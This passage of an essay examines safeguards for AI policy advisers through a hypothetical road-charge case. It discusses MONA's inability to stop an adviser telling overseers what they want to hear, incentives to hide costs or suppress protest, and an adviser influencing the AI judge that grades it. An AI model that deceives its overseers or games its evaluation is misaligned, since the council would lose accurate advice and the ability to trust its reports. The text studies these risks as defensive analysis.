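MONA cannot prevent one-step deception, such as telling the overseer what they want to hear, because the recommender still has an incentive to make a bad plan look good to the person approving it. The recommender also won't learn excellent plans that no overseer would recognise as excellent. Farquhar and colleagues thought the risks from the systems of early 2025 were still too small to justify the possible loss of performance, so they did not recommend the method for those systems.

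For a road charge, the overseer could be a panel that compares the proposed leaflet with the full price list. The panel would notice if the leaflet showed only the off-peak price, but it might miss a misleading claim about asthma that it cannot check.

### Scoring options as though drivers knew the facts

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want from it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part were as it would have been under some default action. The system may still affect people's beliefs, but doing so doesn't raise its score.

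They illustrate this with a simulated agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent scored as though the person were still on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long route.

For the road charge, the default could be that drivers know what they will pay. The table adds the option of launching the charge at once and banning demonstrations, which is assumed to lower the chance of repeal to 0.2.

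| Option | Expected benefit, actual reaction | Expected benefit if drivers knew the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 60 | 60 |
| Phase in with rebates | 72 | 72 |
| Launch at once and hide the cost | 95 | 60 |
| Launch at once and ban demonstrations | 80 | 80 |

Hiding the cost no longer helps, because the concealed launch is given the same 0.4 chance of repeal as an open launch. It therefore scores 60, which is less than phasing in. But the ban now scores highest, because it stops drivers from acting on their beliefs without changing those beliefs. The designers would also have to protect the freedom to protest, and then guard against any other way of suppressing backlash that they had overlooked.

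The designers could also protect too much by holding drivers' opinions fixed, and not just their knowledge of the facts. Rebates reduce anger by changing drivers' opinion of the charge, so phasing in would then have the same 0.4 chance of repeal as launching at once and would be worth only 48. The adviser would recommend launching at once, as it would if it ignored backlash.

False beliefs that people actually hold cause another difficulty. Suppose the chance of drivers forcing a repeal would be only 0.2 if they knew the facts, but a rumour that the charge applies all night has raised it to 0.4. If the adviser scores the options as though drivers knew the facts, launching is worth 80 and ranks first, but it is really worth 60, less than phasing in. The council therefore needs both numbers. The difference of 20 units is how much it could gain by correcting the rumour before the launch. The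 adviser has no incentive to suggest that correction, because its score already assumes that drivers know the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge several practical obstacles. Designers need a map of what causes what, and it is unclear how to draw one for a real city. Beliefs are hard to observe. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the effects the method relies on, although a simulation can calculate them. A council could roughly estimate how informed drivers would react by giving a random sample of them the full price list and asking what they would do, but some would not do what they said. Deciding what counts as delicate is also a moral choice.

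Even a perfect score removes only the incentive to influence people. An adviser with no incentive to mislead drivers could still recommend a leaflet that confuses them. In a simulated recommendation service, the method slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Their interests still drifted because users grew to like whatever they saw more, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

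### What the client should see

None of these methods is reliable enough to let the adviser settle the matter by itself, so it should give the council what it needs to disagree. For the immediate launch, a report might contain the following invented findings, in this order:

1. **Harm to people:** 30,000 drivers will pay the charge, including 2,000 night-shift workers who have no bus to take instead.
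2. **Likely reaction:** the chance of repeal within three years is 0.4, with a plausible range of 0.25 to 0.55.
3. **Reasons:** most of the organised opposition will come from shopkeepers, while the night-shift workers have the most to lose but no organisation.
4. **Track record:** repeal followed 13 of the adviser's 40 earlier forecasts of about 0.4.

The harm comes first because people who cannot retaliate may not be mentioned anywhere else in the report. The range includes 0.28, the point at which launching becomes the better choice, so the council can see that the forecast does not settle the question. The track record suggests that the adviser is a little too pessimistic, although 13 repeals instead of the expected 16 could easily be chance. The council decides how much 2,000 stranded workers matter.

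The adviser's reasons for its forecast are the most useful part for improving the policy, but also the hardest to trust. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that an AI's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that nobody can yet cross-examine a model as a court would an official. They recommend changing the information a system receives to test which parts it relies on. If the adviser attributes the backlash to shopkeepers, an auditor can remove the shopkeepers from the input and see whether it predicts less backlash.

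They would also require stronger safeguards when the stakes are higher. In their example, a court that moves from using AI for research memos to using it for bail recommendations would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, require a human signature and allow appeals. A city could similarly require stronger safeguards for using a forecast to decide where to send the police than for using it to plan a public meeting.

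### Keeping score

An adviser's track record is reliable only if the records behind it are. Della Penna (2026) argues in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that advice should influence the decision but that no adviser should write "the answer key" used to judge it. A council that followed this would keep separate records of the advice, the decision and the evidence for judging the advice. Before deciding, it would also define repeal, set the period to be judged and choose who determines whether repeal has occurred. Otherwise an adviser could describe any charge that survived three months as a success.

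Using a second AI to judge the adviser doesn't guarantee independence. If the judge reads the adviser's own summary of events, the adviser can still influence the grade it receives. Della Penna proves a limit on the damage. When scores run from 0 to 1 and the judge can be off by up to 5 percentage points, honest advice's advantage over dishonest advice can shrink by up to 0.1, which could eliminate a small lead. Larger rewards for good scores wouldn't restore that lead, because they would also increase the incentive to influence the judge.

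The adviser should log a forecast for every option, including the ones it advises against. It can then check the result against the 0.4 forecast if the council rejects the advice and launches at once, or against the 0.1 forecast if the council follows the advice to phase in.

Auditors should score cases where a council heeded the warning separately from cases where it ignored it. Councils that ignore a warning may do so because they know their drivers are unusually calm. If only a quarter of those councils' launches end in repeal, the adviser may still have been right about the cities that listened. Cases decided partly by chance, such as which district went first, give the fairest test. No city will have enough of them, so cities would need to pool their logs.

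### An accurate model of a population can be used against it

The safeguards so far protect people from an adviser with bad incentives. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, worry about clients with bad intentions. In their example, a government could simulate how a country's immigrants behave to find out which support policies would help them get jobs, housing and health care. A nativist government could use the same simulation to learn how immigrants respond to different enforcement operations and plan the most effective deportations. Making the simulation more accurate helps both governments.

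Luo and colleagues also doubt that anyone can properly validate such simulations, and they propose three preconditions for using them:

- **Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings.** The records that developers would check them against may themselves be products of discrimination. Developers should also check the results against what the communities report, and disclose what the model cannot capture.
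- **Do not simulate people without their participation.** Communities should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behaviour. They should also get the results in plain language and a formal chance to contest them.
- **Do not simulate without accountability.** The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it. The commissioning party should not control the validation.

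Developers would publish a report on how they built and tested each simulation, and update it as clients used it.

These rules would improve a well-meaning council's work. Night-shift workers, for instance, might notice that the model assumes everyone can take a bus. But Luo and colleagues go too far when they treat any difference between a simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the model. People also mispredict their own behavior, and some drivers who swear they will never pay a charge end up paying it.

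The rules do least to restrain the government in the immigration example, which is very unlikely to invite immigrants to help plan their deportation. Luo and colleagues hope that voluntary norms can work while few people build these simulations, but such norms restrain only those who accept them. Taking part can also harm immigrants, because correcting a model for a friendly government makes it more accurate for the next government, which may be hostile. Immigrants might reasonably refuse to take part unless the law limits how later governments can use the model.

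Applied strictly, the participation rule would also prevent a foreign army from simulating most of the villagers it operates among. The army could still use statistical forecasts of violence, which do not simulate people, and it could ask villagers about its methods without revealing its next raid.

### Asking people instead

A council can often ask people what they think instead of simulating their reactions, and AI has made this cheaper. For *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used an AI interviewer to hold more than 90 spoken interviews in two days, each lasting about 45 minutes. At the $10 an hour they paid, paying participants for 90 interviews would cost less than $700, while a citizens' assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

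The experiment was about losers' consent, which means that people accept a decision as legitimate even though it went against them. The 181 participants were paid Americans, and the experiment used three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. Participants did the AI interview, explored a display of other people's views, did both, or did neither. The display placed each person on a scale of support for the proposal, and participants could listen to recordings of people explaining the experiences behind their views. All participants then learned that the decision had gone against them.

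The table shows the effect of the display on people who had not done the interview.

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | +0.77 |
| Trust in the outcome | +0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by it | +0.34 (p = 0.06) |
| Support for the policy | +0.10 (p = 0.32) |

People trusted the decision more without coming to agree with it. A council should hope for this result from an honest process, since it leaves opponents free to keep objecting. The interview alone made people feel 0.51 standard deviations more heard. But among people who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.18, perhaps because they had put more into the process and were more disappointed to lose.

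The experiment also shows how a council could abuse such a tool to win acceptance for an unpopular decision. To make every participant's side lose, Fulay and colleagues chose which profiles each person saw, so that the average view on the display matched the announced result. A supporter of the minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw the reverse. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but finding their own recording in the display reassured them. Greater trust is therefore poor evidence that a process was fair, and outsiders need to be able to check the count.

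Asking people their position is also more accurate than predicting it. GPT-4.1 read the interviews and predicted people's positions correctly 82 percent of the time. A council that talks to someone for 45 minutes can ask them directly. In follow-up interviews, participants also wanted reasons for the decision and a chance to amend the proposal, and an amendment might remove the cause of the backlash.

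Consultation has its own weaknesses. The participants were paid volunteers reacting to pretend decisions, and real drivers may be less forgiving. Open consultations also favour organised groups. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that one person with an AI can now submit thousands of distinct and plausible comments, which officials may have a legal duty to process. Inviting a random sample of residents instead of holding an open consultation avoids much of this. Simulation is still useful for narrowing fifty versions of a charge to three worth asking about.

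A client may prefer to simulate drivers' reactions to a charge because this can be done in secret. Asking real drivers gives them time to organise against the charge.

### Clients who want to suppress opposition

Suppose a mayor asks which neighbourhoods will organise against the charge, who will lead them and whether arresting ten of the leaders would end the campaign. A forecaster trained only for accuracy would answer as well as it could. This would not be manipulation, because it would deceive nobody, but a good account of who is angry and why would make the arrests more effective. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave misuse of an honest forecaster outside their safety argument. Path-specific scoring doesn't prevent it either, because the mayor chooses the action.

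The company that provides the adviser could refuse to forecast what named people will do, or how arrests, surveillance and bans would affect lawful protest. A council that wants to improve its charge would lose little, because it needs to know that night-shift workers have no bus, not which of them is likely to start a petition.

Other requests are harder to sort. Police protecting a refugee hotel need to know where and when a mob might gather, and police planning to break up a peaceful march would ask almost the same question, so the provider has to judge the client as well as the request. It could restrict detailed forecasts to approved clients with a stated purpose, and let an independent auditor read a log of their requests. The design by Bengio and colleagues can also withhold an answer when it forecasts that giving it would cause too much harm. But someone has to decide what counts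 as harm and how much is too much, and a government that runs its own copy of the software can change both decisions.

A determined government can also build its own forecaster, so refusal may only make repression slower and more expensive. Refusal also gives power to the companies that refuse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that when governments depend on a few AI developers, those developers' rules can override the choices of elected officials. A company that refuses to help a mayor arrest protesters is using that power well, but it could also withhold forecasts from a council whose policies it dislikes. If companies published their grounds for refusing, legislators and courts could at least challenge them.
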